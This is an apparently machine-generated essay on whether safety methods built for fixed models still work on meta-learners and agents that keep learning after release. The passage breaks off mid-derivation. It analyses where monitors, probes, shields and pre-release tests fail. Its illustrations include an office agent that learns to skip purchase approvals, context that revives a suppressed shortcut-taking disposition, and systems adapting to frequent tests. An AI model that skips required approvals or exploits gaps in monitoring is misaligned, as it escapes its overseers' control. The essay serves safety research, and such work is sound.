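# Does safety tooling built for specialized models transfer to meta-learners?

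## Specialized models, meta-learners and safety tooling

Safety tooling is the set of methods developers use to make an AI model safe, test its safety, and keep it safe after release. Developers built much of it for models that do a known set of tasks and do not change once released. Many current AI systems take on tasks that nobody listed in advance and learn new ones while in use. Whether safety tooling still works on these systems probably depends on the method, since some methods rely much more than others on the tasks being known and the model staying the same.

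A tumor classifier is a simple example of those conditions. It labels a scan "tumor" or "no tumor". Its makers can test it on scans it has never processed, count its mistakes, and expect about the same error rate next month, provided the hospital's scanners and patients stay roughly the same. An office agent, by contrast, is a language model with access to a firm's files and software. In its first week, it learns who approves purchases, how the firm words its contracts and which database to trust. By the end of that week, it does work that it couldn't have done when its developer tested it.

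Such agents are already on sale. In February 2026, OpenAI launched Frontier, a platform on which firms run AI agents. Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) reports that Frontier includes tools that help agents learn over time, from feedback, what good work looks like. OpenAI modeled the platform on how firms onboard new staff, and promises on its product page that agents will build "durable institutional memory".

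The tumor classifier is a specialized model, which its makers train and test for one known task or family of tasks. The office agent is built on a meta-learner, a system that has trained across many tasks and can therefore learn a new one quickly from a little experience. Specialized models can also change after release. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) studied models whose one job was to predict when machines at Bosch need maintenance, across 25 product configurations and five years. The best of these models kept learning from new configurations while retaining what they had learned about earlier ones, and cost-related indicators were more than 40% lower than with the comparison methods. A safety method may therefore depend on the task being fixed, on the model being fixed, or on both.

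### Learning in two loops

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, has two loops. The inner loop learns one task from a small amount of experience. The outer loop runs across many tasks and adjusts the inner loop's starting point so that the next task takes less experience to learn.

Hoppmann and Scholz (2026), in *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, use pictures of animals to explain how meta-learning differs from ordinary training. An ordinary classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using 80% of the pictures, with 10% kept for checking progress and 10% for a final test. A good test score doesn't show whether the model could tell cats from horses, because the task includes no horses. Hoppmann and Scholz turn this into a meta-learning problem by adding many more animals and cutting the supply to ten pictures of each, too few to train an ordinary classifier properly. Telling cats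 from dogs is now one task, and telling cats from horses is another. Both belong to a task distribution, which is the range of tasks a system meets and how often it meets each. General skills carry over between tasks, such as finding the animal in the picture and recognizing the shape of an ear.

Write $p(T)$ for the task distribution and $\varphi$ for the knowledge that all its tasks share. For each task $T_i$, the inner loop starts from $\varphi$, learns from a few training examples, and arrives at task-specific parameters $\theta_i'(\varphi)$. The outer loop looks for the $\varphi$ that gives the lowest expected loss once this learning has taken place:

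$$\min_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{T_i \sim p(T)}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}\left(\theta_i'(\varphi),\, \varphi,\, X^{i}_{\text{test}}\right)\right]$$

Here $X^{i}_{\text{test}}$ stands for test examples from task $i$, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{meta}}$ measures the error on them, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over tasks drawn from $p(T)$. (Hoppmann and Scholz state the formula with the best possible parameters for each task, which a real inner loop can only approximate.)

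The formula scores a system after it has learned. A proper test of a meta-learner also holds $\varphi$ fixed and lets the system adapt to each unfamiliar task before grading it. A safety test run before this adaptation does not measure the adapted system. The formula also averages only over tasks from $p(T)$ and measures success at those tasks, so nothing in the outer loop preserves a safety requirement unless someone writes it into the loss.

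Some early examples came from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network, which carries memory from one step to the next, on slot-machine problems where the agent has to find out which of several arms pays best. A slow, ordinary algorithm set the network's weights over many such problems. On a new problem, the network learned quickly through changes in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs. With five arms and ten pulls, it collected 6.7 rewards on average, compared with 5.0 for random choice. This was about the same as the 6.6 collected by the Gittins index, a method designed for such problems. On the hardest version, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7.

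In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 two-armed bandit problems, then froze its weights and gave it 300 new ones. The network still learned within each problem, and did better than two standard algorithms with theoretical guarantees. A network that did not receive the reward among its inputs performed at chance, which is good evidence that the learning depended on the inputs. Wang and colleagues also stressed that the procedure a network learns can differ starkly from the algorithm that trained it. A developer may therefore understand the training algorithm fully and still not know how the system learns in use.

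### Why large language models count as meta-learners

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, described the result of pretraining a large language model as meta-learning, even though the training had no explicit two-loop objective. The outer loop is pretraining, the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, over a huge body of text. The inner loop runs as the model processes a prompt or conversation, which changes its behavior but not its weights. Brown and colleagues called this in-context learning. GPT-3's score on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with no examples to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a larger set.

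Ordinary text supplies the many tasks that meta-learning needs. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, argue that training on any sequences will produce some in-context learning if earlier material helps predict later material better than the current item and its position alone do. One of their examples is a trophy that doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big. To work out what "it" refers to, a model has to extract a relation from the first half of the sentence and apply it in the second, which is a small version of learning a task from examples. On this view, following instructions, playing a role and continuing a series of numbers are on the same spectrum as the learning that Brown and colleagues measured.

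A model can learn in context without being trained on language. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested Evo2, a model trained only to predict the next letter of DNA. They wrote eight-bit strings in DNA letters, applied one of 100 hidden rules to each string, and asked the model to continue the pattern. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of examples. The two larger Evo2 models passed 40% at 128 examples, while a baseline that guessed the most common output did not improve.

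Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognized tasks from its training. The difference matters for safety because testers can in principle find an existing ability before release, but not one that a user's examples create later. The DNA experiment suggests real learning, at least for simple rules, because Breslow and colleagues assigned the letters at random in each trial and the rules required no knowledge of biology.

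They also caution against treating all in-context learners alike. In the work they review, models that developers train explicitly to learn from examples generalize poorly beyond their training tasks, while large language models adapt far more widely. A result about a small network that plays slot machines may therefore not hold for a language model. Language models have limits too, since in-context learning cannot work when the new tasks are unrelated to the pretraining tasks, as *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) points out. For a model trained on much of the internet, though, this excludes fewer tasks than it might seem to.

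### Four levels of learning after release

In-context learning is one form of deployment-time learning, which means any lasting or temporary learning after release, through context, through stored memory or skills, or through weights. (A skill is a reusable file of instructions or code that an agent loads, or writes, to do a kind of task.) Many researchers call it continual learning. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, distinguish four levels according to what experience can change:

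- A frozen system does not adapt at all, whether across the turns of a conversation, across separate sessions or across users.
- An in-context system gathers information over the turns of one session and loses it when the session ends.
- A storage-based system can also write to an outside store, such as a memory file or a library of skills, and read from it in later sessions. Its weights stay as they were.
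- In a parameter-based system, the weights or other parts of the system's own structure change in response to experience. Test-time training, which updates the weights on the input at hand before the model answers, belongs here.

Pacchiardi and colleagues say that context and memory features are already widely used, and that changing weights after release is a subject of research. They exclude new versions that a developer releases and one-off retraining that a user orders, because a person decides on the change in both cases. The levels can occur together, as in an office agent that learns both by following a conversation and by keeping notes.

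One query shows how the levels differ. Suppose a firm requires its finance director to approve any purchase above $5,000, and an employee asks the agent, "Who has to approve this $7,000 purchase?"

| Level | What the agent has to go on | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | The question alone | "That depends on your firm's rules," to every user on every day |
| In-context | The purchasing policy, which the employee pasted in earlier | The finance director, until the session ends |
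| Storage-based | A note that the agent saved last week | The finance director, in new sessions too, until someone changes the note |
| Parameter-based | Weights that have shifted through training on past approvals | The finance director, with no policy in the conversation and no note on file |

The agent can also learn bad lessons through the same channels. If staff at this firm often skip the approval and nothing happens, the agent may learn that approval is optional. A supervisor could find that lesson in a saved note and delete it, but if the agent learned it through a change to its weights, there is no text to delete. How far a lesson spreads depends on whether the developer keeps a separate store or set of weights for each user or pools them. If they are pooled, one customer's habits could affect the answers that another customer gets.

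Pacchiardi and colleagues put all four levels into one notation. Let $z_{s,t}$ be the system's internal state after turn $t$ of session $s$. The state may include earlier inputs and outputs, memories and weights. After each turn the system updates it, using the input it received, the output it gave and any feedback from its surroundings. The answer to an input $x$ is then a draw from the distribution

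$$p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t},\, x).$$

For a frozen system, $z_{s,t} = z_{0,0}$ at all times, so the distribution of its answers depends only on $x$, and a tester who tries $x$ before release samples from the same distribution as users. At the other three levels, the tester samples from $p(\,\cdot \mid z_{0,0}, x)$ and the user from $p(\,\cdot \mid z_{s,t}, x)$. These distributions may be similar or very different, and the test does not show which. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that testers should study a system's behavioral trajectory, which is how its abilities and tendencies change as it learns in use.

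The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual life of a language model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. The freeze applies only to the weights. A chatbot that takes account of what its user wrote two turns ago is not a frozen system, even if its weights never change.

### The tools and the evidence about them

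The main kinds of safety tooling act at different points in a model's life:

- Safety training adjusts the weights so that the model refuses harmful requests and behaves as its developer intends.
- Data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before the model can learn it.
- Benchmarks put a fixed set of questions or tasks to the model and score the results; they make up much of pre-release evaluation, the testing of the version that is about to go out.
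- In red-teaming, people or other models try to provoke harmful behavior, often over many turns.
- Input and output monitors check what goes into a model and what comes out, and block or flag what looks harmful.
- Chain-of-thought monitors read the reasoning that a model writes down on the way to its answer.
- A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept, such as truth, from a model's internal activations.
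- Steering adds a chosen direction to those activations in order to change the model's behavior.
- Shielding blocks any action that would break a formal rule, and constrained training methods, its relatives in reinforcement learning, let an agent pursue reward only within a set limit on harm.
- Permissions restrict which files, tools and accounts an agent can reach; Axios lists them among Frontier's features.

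Several kinds of evidence bear on which of these keep working on a meta-learner. Analysis of the methods comes first because it shows which of them assume fixed tasks or fixed behavior. Theory comes next, and can settle what holds for every system of a given type, as long as real systems fit its assumptions. Controlled experiments follow. Some train models and check whether safety carries over to new tasks, while others vary only the prompt and leave the weights unchanged. These experiments can isolate a cause, though often in settings much simpler than an office. The next kinds of evidence are measurements inside models of how well probes and steering keep working as the context grows, and experiments in which the weights change during use. Simulated deployments let agents build up memories, tools and skills over many tasks, which is closer to the office agent's first week but makes it harder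 to tell what caused a failure. Studies of testing then examine whether a result from before release stays valid once a system has acquired new skills. The final evidence comes from systems in actual use, together with expert forecasts of how later ones will learn.

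## What each safety method assumes about tasks and weights

The definition of a safety method usually shows what has to stay the same for the method to work. Across the main methods, four assumptions matter:

- Fixed tasks: the tasks that the system meets in use come from the same task distribution as those its developer used to build and test the safety method.
- Fixed weights: the system runs on the weights that the developer trained and tested.
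- Stable features: a pattern in the model's internal activations means the same thing in use as it did when the developer studied it.
- No carry-over: nothing from one session or user affects what the system does in another session or for another user.

One of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. If a hospital replaces its scanners, the tumor classifier's inputs change but its weights do not. An office agent that saves a note about purchase approvals carries information between sessions, also without changing its weights. Updating the weights may also change what the internal features mean, though a small update might leave most of them unchanged.

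A method whose guarantee depends on an assumption may still work when that assumption is false. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for one poison may well refuse requests for another that its developer never listed. The definition shows where a method could fail, but finding out whether it does requires experiments.

### Methods with formal guarantees

Out-of-distribution detection flags inputs that are unlike a model's training data, so that a person can check them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) frames it as a statistical test on a single input $x$. Let $P$ be the distribution of the training inputs and $\mathcal{Q}$ a family of other distributions. The test decides between

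$$H_0: x \sim P \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_A: x \sim Q,\; Q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

The detector scores $x$ and flags it if the score falls below a threshold. This suits the tumor classifier, since a picture of a knee clearly does not come from $P$. It is harder to apply to the office agent, because new tasks are a normal part of the agent's job and a strict detector would flag much of its useful work. Widening $P$ to cover everything the agent might do would leave the detector with little to flag. The absence of a flag is also reassuring only if the system still handles familiar inputs as it did in testing, which depends on its weights and memory.

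The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) gives another definition, in which the detector looks for inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". This fits a meta-learner better, but the set of such inputs changes as the system learns, so a threshold set before release would go out of date.

Certified robustness gives a proof that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. In randomized smoothing, one way to get such a proof, the developer adds random noise to the input many times and takes the most common answer. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) defines the smoothed classifier as

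$$g_\theta(x) = \arg\max_{k \in [m]} \; \mathbb{P}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\left[f_\theta(x + \delta) = k\right],$$

where $f_\theta$ is the original classifier with weights $\theta$, $[m]$ is the list of possible labels, and $\delta$ is the noise. The proof covers every altered input within a certain distance of $x$, a region that *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows to be a ball. It holds for one input, one list of labels and one set of weights, so any update to the weights means computing it again. It also covers the wrong kind of change for an office agent. An attacker would more likely hide a false instruction in a document than alter a few pixels, and an extra paragraph is not a small change in this sense.

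Shielding assumes less than either of these methods. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a shield from a safety specification and an abstraction of the environment. The specification states what must always or never happen, in a formal language called temporal logic. The abstraction is a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. They then treat the problem as a game in which the environment chooses what happens next, the agent chooses an action, and the agent loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. The winning region contains every state from which the agent can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks any action that could lead out of that region.

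Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 liters. Water flows out at 0 to 1 liter per second, and in at 1 to 2 liters per second while a valve is open. Each valve setting has to last at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters. It therefore acts well before anything goes wrong. The game has 602 states even for this simple tank.

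This construction doesn't use the agent's weights, so the agent can keep learning behind the shield. *Follow the STARs* (2025) contrasts this with building the specification into the agent, which a developer has to redo whenever the goals, rewards or environment change. In *SafeAdapt*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) agree that a shield can guarantee safety even after unrestricted adaptation. But they warn that it may hide that the agent has forgotten how to act safely, which would matter if someone removed the shield.

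The guarantee depends on the abstraction. If the real environment does something the abstraction rules out, the construction counts the game as won and the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a plumber fits a wider pipe that lets in 4 liters per second. The shield would still allow the agent to open the valve at 93 liters, and the tank could overflow within three seconds.

A firm could probably build a shield for its $5,000 approval rule if every purchase went through one form. Even then, the shield would allow a $7,000 purchase split into two $3,500 orders unless someone had anticipated that. Listing the states and actions for the rest of an office agent's work would be much harder, and each new tool would add to the list. This is a good reason to accept Pacchiardi and colleagues' view that the formalism behind shielding does not transfer cleanly to general-purpose models that keep learning.

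They say the same of constrained Markov decision processes, which limit expected harm instead of blocking single actions. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds costs, such as damage to a robot, and a limit on each. A policy $\pi$, the rule by which the agent picks actions, is acceptable if its expected total cost $J_{C_i}(\pi)$ stays within every limit $d_i$:

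$$\Pi_C = \{\pi : J_{C_i}(\pi) \le d_i \text{ for all } i\}.$$

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, devised a training algorithm that stays close to these limits at every update. The weights may therefore change, provided that this algorithm changes them. In the worst case, the cost after an update satisfies

$$J_{C_i}(\pi_{\text{new}}) \le d_i + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

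Here $\delta$ limits the size of the update, $\gamma$ sets how much later costs count, and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from choosing one action by the new policy instead of the old. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the second term is about 1,400 times $\epsilon$, so the guarantee can be very loose even where the algorithm does well in practice. All the expectations use one set of transition probabilities, so the bound covers one task. The policy also depends only on the current state, with no memory of earlier episodes.

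Recent work relaxes some of these conditions. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that meets a new task after training and learns it from context alone. They require the expected cost to stay within a budget in every episode $k$ of the new task:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} G(\tau_k)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right] \le B \;\text{ for all } k,$$

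where $G$ is the reward in an episode $\tau_k$, $G_c$ is the cost and $B$ is the budget. The limit thus applies while the agent is still learning as well as afterwards. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a shield to agents of this kind, and *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also studies adaptation to unseen tasks with the weights fixed. In the setting that Moeini and colleagues define, though, the agent receives a cost signal after every action. An office agent would seldom get one, since nobody puts a number on the harm done by each email.

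Anisimov and colleagues relax the assumption of fixed weights instead. They calculate a region around the original weights within which the agent picks a safe action in every dangerous state of its old task, and they move the weights back into that region after each update. The method assumes that someone has labeled the unsafe actions in advance and that the old and new tasks share the same states and actions. It keeps the agent safe on the old task but does not guarantee safety against hazards that exist only in the new one.

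### Methods that train safety into the weights

Preference training, often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually begins with people comparing pairs of answers from a model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model then trains to score well with it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective, which in shorter notation is

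$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[R_\pi(x) - \beta K_\pi(x)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and $R_\pi(x)$ is the average score that the reward model gives to the answers of the language model $\pi$. The second term, $K_\pi(x)$, measures how far those answers have moved from those of a reference version, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of answers it trained on. (The method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced pursues the same objective without a separate reward model.)

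The average runs over the prompts in $\mathcal{D}$, so a type of prompt missing from $\mathcal{D}$ adds nothing to the objective, and training does not directly shape how the model answers it. Good behavior may still carry over to such prompts, but the objective does not require it. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) similarly warns that the reward signal behind a model's behavior may fail to generalize to a new type of prompt.

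How much could this matter? Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound on the gap between measured and true performance. One part of it is the reward model's error on its own training data, multiplied by a coefficient for how far use differs from training. The share of that coefficient that comes from prompts is

$$\mathcal{C}_{\text{prompt}} = \sqrt{\sum_x \frac{u(x)^2}{\ell(x)}},$$

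where $\ell(x)$ is the share of the labeled data that a prompt makes up and $u(x)$ is its share of the prompts in use. If the two match, the coefficient is 1. Suppose that one type of task makes up 1% of the labeled prompts and 30% of the prompts in use, with the mix inside each type unchanged. The coefficient is then about 3.1, so this part of the bound roughly triples. If the labeled data contains no prompts of that type, the ratio has a zero in the denominator and the bound gives no guarantee at all.

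Tang and colleagues analyze a model after training has finished, so their analysis assumes fixed weights. Stored memory causes a less obvious problem because saved notes become part of the model's prompt. An agent that adds notes to its memory therefore changes its own prompt distribution, even if its users keep asking for the same things.

Training on stated principles might cope better with new tasks, since a principle can apply to cases that nobody listed. In one such method, deliberative alignment, the developer sorts training prompts into safety categories and writes a policy for each. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes how a strong reasoning model receives a prompt with the relevant policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A weaker model can then train on these examples to learn to identify the right policy and reason from it. But the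 developer wrote the categories before release, and a new kind of harm might match none of them. The learned habit is also stored in the weights, where later training could change it.

*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) argues that memorizing a fixed specification is inflexible, because specifications differ between applications and change over time. It proposes that the model instead reason about the current specification when it answers. A firm could then raise its approval limit from $5,000 to $10,000 by editing a document. The weights would no longer have to store the rule, although the model would still have to follow the document reliably.

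Data filtering keeps dangerous knowledge from entering a model, and unlearning trains an existing model to lose it. Either can help on tasks nobody foresaw, as long as the developer has correctly identified the dangerous knowledge, because a model without knowledge of how to make a toxin cannot produce instructions for it in a poem, a computer program or a chemistry lesson.

Data filtering and unlearning both depend on the model not acquiring the unwanted knowledge later. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a post about language-model agents, notes that current models can already look up material that developers filtered out, but can absorb only a limited amount of it in context. An agent that kept what it learned could absorb far more. The new material would also be hard to screen. When a customer retrains a model through a developer's service, the developer can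 scan the whole dataset, but an attacker could show a learning agent one innocent-looking piece at a time. The same reasoning applies to unlearning, since the agent could relearn what its developer removed.

### Methods that act while the model runs

Probes and steering depend on the meaning of the model's activations. A simple probe takes a vector of activations $h$ and computes

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

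where $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The developer fits $w$ and $b$ to labeled examples, such as true and false statements. Steering replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a chosen direction and $\alpha$ is the strength of the push. Both $w$ and $v$ normally stay as the developer set them. If the model comes to represent truth along a different direction, the probe will give wrong readings and the steering will push the wrong way. A weight update could cause this, and so perhaps could a long conversation, with the weights unchanged.

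In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan lists probes and other classifiers that run during use among the tools that might still work on a system that keeps learning, but adds that these tools had not yet been tested in this setting and would probably not be enough on their own. Probes need only a fraction of the compute that a language-model classifier uses for comparable performance.

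An input monitor sits outside the model. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, describe a monitor with a decision function $\Phi$ that reads the request $x$:

$$y' = \begin{cases} y_{\text{refusal}} & \text{if } \Phi(x) = 1 \\ M(\mathcal{R} \oplus x) & \text{if } \Phi(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

If $\Phi(x) = 1$ for a request $x$, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise the model $M$ receives the request with a safety report $\mathcal{R}$ in front of it. The function $\Phi$ does not use the model's weights, so changing them does not break it directly. Memory is more of a problem because a request's meaning can depend on the agent's notes. If an employee writes "Order the chemicals the usual way", the request looks harmless, and only the notes show what "the usual way" means. A monitor that cannot read those notes relies on nothing carrying over from earlier tasks.

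Calibrating monitors can also reintroduce the assumption that the model stays the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that developers calibrate input, output and chain-of-thought monitors using tests of the released version. A chain-of-thought monitor may then raise false alarms about tasks the system has since learned to do properly, and may miss failures that come with new ways of reasoning. Saved notes could make this worse, because once the office agent has a note that approval is optional, it can act on the note without writing out how it reached that conclusion.

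A change of tasks alone can make a monitor less effective. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that a monitor catches 95% of bad outputs on familiar tasks and 40% on new ones. Suppose too that bad outputs are equally common on both. When new tasks make up 1% of traffic, the overall detection rate is

$$0.99 \times 95\% + 0.01 \times 40\% = 94.45\%.$$

When they grow to 30% of traffic, it becomes

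$$0.70 \times 95\% + 0.30 \times 40\% = 78.5\%.$$

The monitor now misses more than one in five bad outputs, up from about one in 18, though it has not changed. In a retest on familiar tasks, it would still catch 95% of bad outputs. If bad outputs were twice as common on new tasks, overall detection would fall further, to about 70%.

The size of the drop depends on the gap between 95% and 40%, and that gap may be small for some monitors, such as an output filter that blocks toxic language or credit card numbers. A credit card number is the same in a contract, a spreadsheet or a new kind of task, and detecting it does not depend on how the model produced it. The filter only has to recognize its category in whatever format new tasks use. It does not require fixed weights, stable features or a ban on carry-over.

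This is the best argument that some existing tools will transfer, and Pacchiardi and colleagues accept part of it. They expect filters to remain useful for clearly harmful outputs and for content that learning does not affect, but object that a system may develop new abilities or tendencies that the filters miss or catch too late. Both points seem right. A filter could stop the office agent from sending out a customer's card number, but the message "Purchase order sent" would be the same whether or not the finance director had approved the purchase.

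### Pre-release evaluation and the last-mover advantage

Pre-release evaluation needs fixed tasks, fixed weights and no carry-over, because its results describe one version of a system on the tasks testers chose. It does not need stable features unless the testers look inside the model. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which assumes less than some other tests and checks that an answer stays the same under changes that should not matter. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws equally by day and by night, and a tester can check this even after the laws have changed. The result still applies only to the version tested.

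Today's evaluations and much safety training benefit from what *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls the "last-mover advantage". The weights are normally frozen before release, so safety work comes after the last learning step with a lasting effect. If pretraining has given the model a bad habit, safety training may correct it, and if that fails, evaluations may reveal it. In-context learning already happens after this safety work, but its effects end with the session.

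Deployment-time learning removes this advantage when its effects last. An office agent might learn in its fourth week that approval is optional, after the developer has finished correcting and testing it. The developer also has less control over what the agent learns. Before release, the developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behavior, but afterward the agent learns from whatever helps it do well at its job. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their hours when their employer pays by the hour.

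A developer could try repeating the safety training so that it is again the last change to the agent's weights. The post discusses a proposal to give the agent a small amount of extra training each day before it goes back to work. Chan is less hopeful about repetition because the main reinforcement-learning stage of safety training is too expensive to run repeatedly. A short daily top-up would cost much less, but it would also be less likely to undo what the agent had learned.

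Repeated testing also has problems. According to the post, testers could build an artificial memory as large as a real one, but would struggle to reproduce months of events that each depend on earlier ones. Chan adds that a system might learn from frequent tests and adapt to them, which would make good scores less informative.

Shields, probes and monitors run every time the system acts, including after each learning step, so their timing is not a problem. They can still fail if their rules, directions or thresholds no longer fit the system or its tasks.

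### Predictions for each method

In the table, "yes" means the method's definition or usual calibration relies on the assumption, and "partly" means it relies on it only in some versions or to a limited degree. The predictions are for a meta-learner that is given new tasks and keeps some of what it learns.

| Method | Fixed tasks | Fixed weights | Stable features | No carry-over | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
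| Out-of-distribution detection | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Flags much ordinary new work |
| Certified robustness | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Holds only for the tested weights and small input changes |
| Shielding | Yes | No | No | No | Survives learning, but lapses when new tools or conditions fall outside its model |
| Constrained decision processes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Limits harm on the original task; needs a cost signal on new ones |
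| Preference training | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Weakens as tasks move away from the labeled prompts |
| Training on stated principles | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Carries over to new tasks better than preference training; later weight changes can still erode it |
| Data filtering and unlearning | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Works until the system can gather and keep the missing knowledge |
| Probes and steering | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Fail when features shift, even if the weights do not |
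| Input monitors and general output monitors | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Catch a smaller share of harm as new tasks grow or memory fills |
| Chain-of-thought monitors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Give more false alarms and miss new kinds of failure |
| Output filters for fixed content | Partly | No | No | No | Transfer best, but only for harm that is visible in the output |
| Pre-release evaluation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Becomes less informative the more the system learns |

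## What theory can guarantee for a system that learns new tasks

The definition of a safety method shows which assumptions it needs, but not how a meta-learner will behave when they fail. Mathematics can partly predict that behavior. The results are exact for idealized learners, so how well they apply to an office agent depends largely on how closely it resembles one.

### What meta-training produces

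A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each task it might face, and revises these probabilities as evidence comes in. *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) showed that meta-training pushes a system with memory toward behaving like such a learner, even though nobody programs Bayes' rule into it.

Training follows the outer loop described earlier, with one task $\theta$ drawn at a time, and nobody tells the system which task it has. Suppose that the system has to predict the next observation, and that its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. If $P(\theta)$ is the prior probability of task $\theta$, the best possible prediction after the observations $x_{<t}$ is

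$$\pi^*(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid \theta, x_{<t}).$$

Training leads the system toward a predictor that averages the predictions for the separate tasks, weighting each by how probable that task is given the observations so far. This happens because, among training sequences that begin the same way, the next observation occurs with the frequencies given by that average. A system that has learned these frequencies behaves as if it were applying Bayes' rule. It also adapts quickly, because its expected total extra loss, compared with a predictor that knew the true task $\theta^*$ from the start, is at most $\log(1/P(\theta^*))$. For a task with a prior probability of one in a thousand, that is about ten bits, however long the sequence.

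Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandit tasks, all simple enough to have a known optimal solution. Their trained recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents. Mikulik and colleagues could also largely translate the networks' internal states into those of the optimal agents. They add that a network will match the optimal agent only if it can represent the optimal strategy and training reaches it. On harder problems training may not reach the optimal strategy, which could explain why Duan and colleagues' network did worse than the Gittins index on bandit tasks with 50 arms.

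An agent can be optimal for its training tasks and still be unsafe. Suppose a developer trains an office agent on many simulated firms. Skipping an approval saves time, and most firms punish it, but a few lax ones do not. A Bayes-optimal agent would learn to infer which kind of firm it is in and to skip approvals once the evidence for a lax firm is strong enough. The developer may have wanted the agent always to get approval, but training has made this depend on evidence that arrives after release. If every training firm had punished skipping heavily enough, the optimal agent would always have gotten approval, at least on tasks from the same distribution.

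Meta-learning can also arise without anyone designing a set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues describe a system that learns from one long stream of data. Because its memory is limited, it must repeatedly return to some earlier memory state, and the stretches between returns act like separate tasks. The researchers warn that developers cannot easily control what such a system learns to learn.

### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

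Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, applied a similar idea to language models. A biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that predicts text well has to infer from the opening sentences that it is processing a biography. Xie and colleagues call this hidden pattern a concept. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" looks unlike any ordinary document, but its examples share a concept that the model can infer in the same way:

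$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

They proved that, with enough examples, the model's most likely answer becomes the right one for the prompt's concept, if that concept is distinct enough from the others. The proof assumes that the concept was among those that generated the pretraining data and that the model fits that data perfectly.

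According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), for any single task with a prior probability above zero, some long enough prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor behave optimally. So if safety training makes a bad disposition improbable without removing it, the right context can bring it back.

Suppose that an office agent's disposition to take shortcuts has a prior probability of 0.1%. Each example in its context is a past job where someone took a shortcut and nothing went wrong, and each is three times as likely if shortcuts are the right pattern to follow as if they are not. After $n$ examples, the odds in favor of shortcuts are

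$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 3^n = \frac{3^n}{999}.$$

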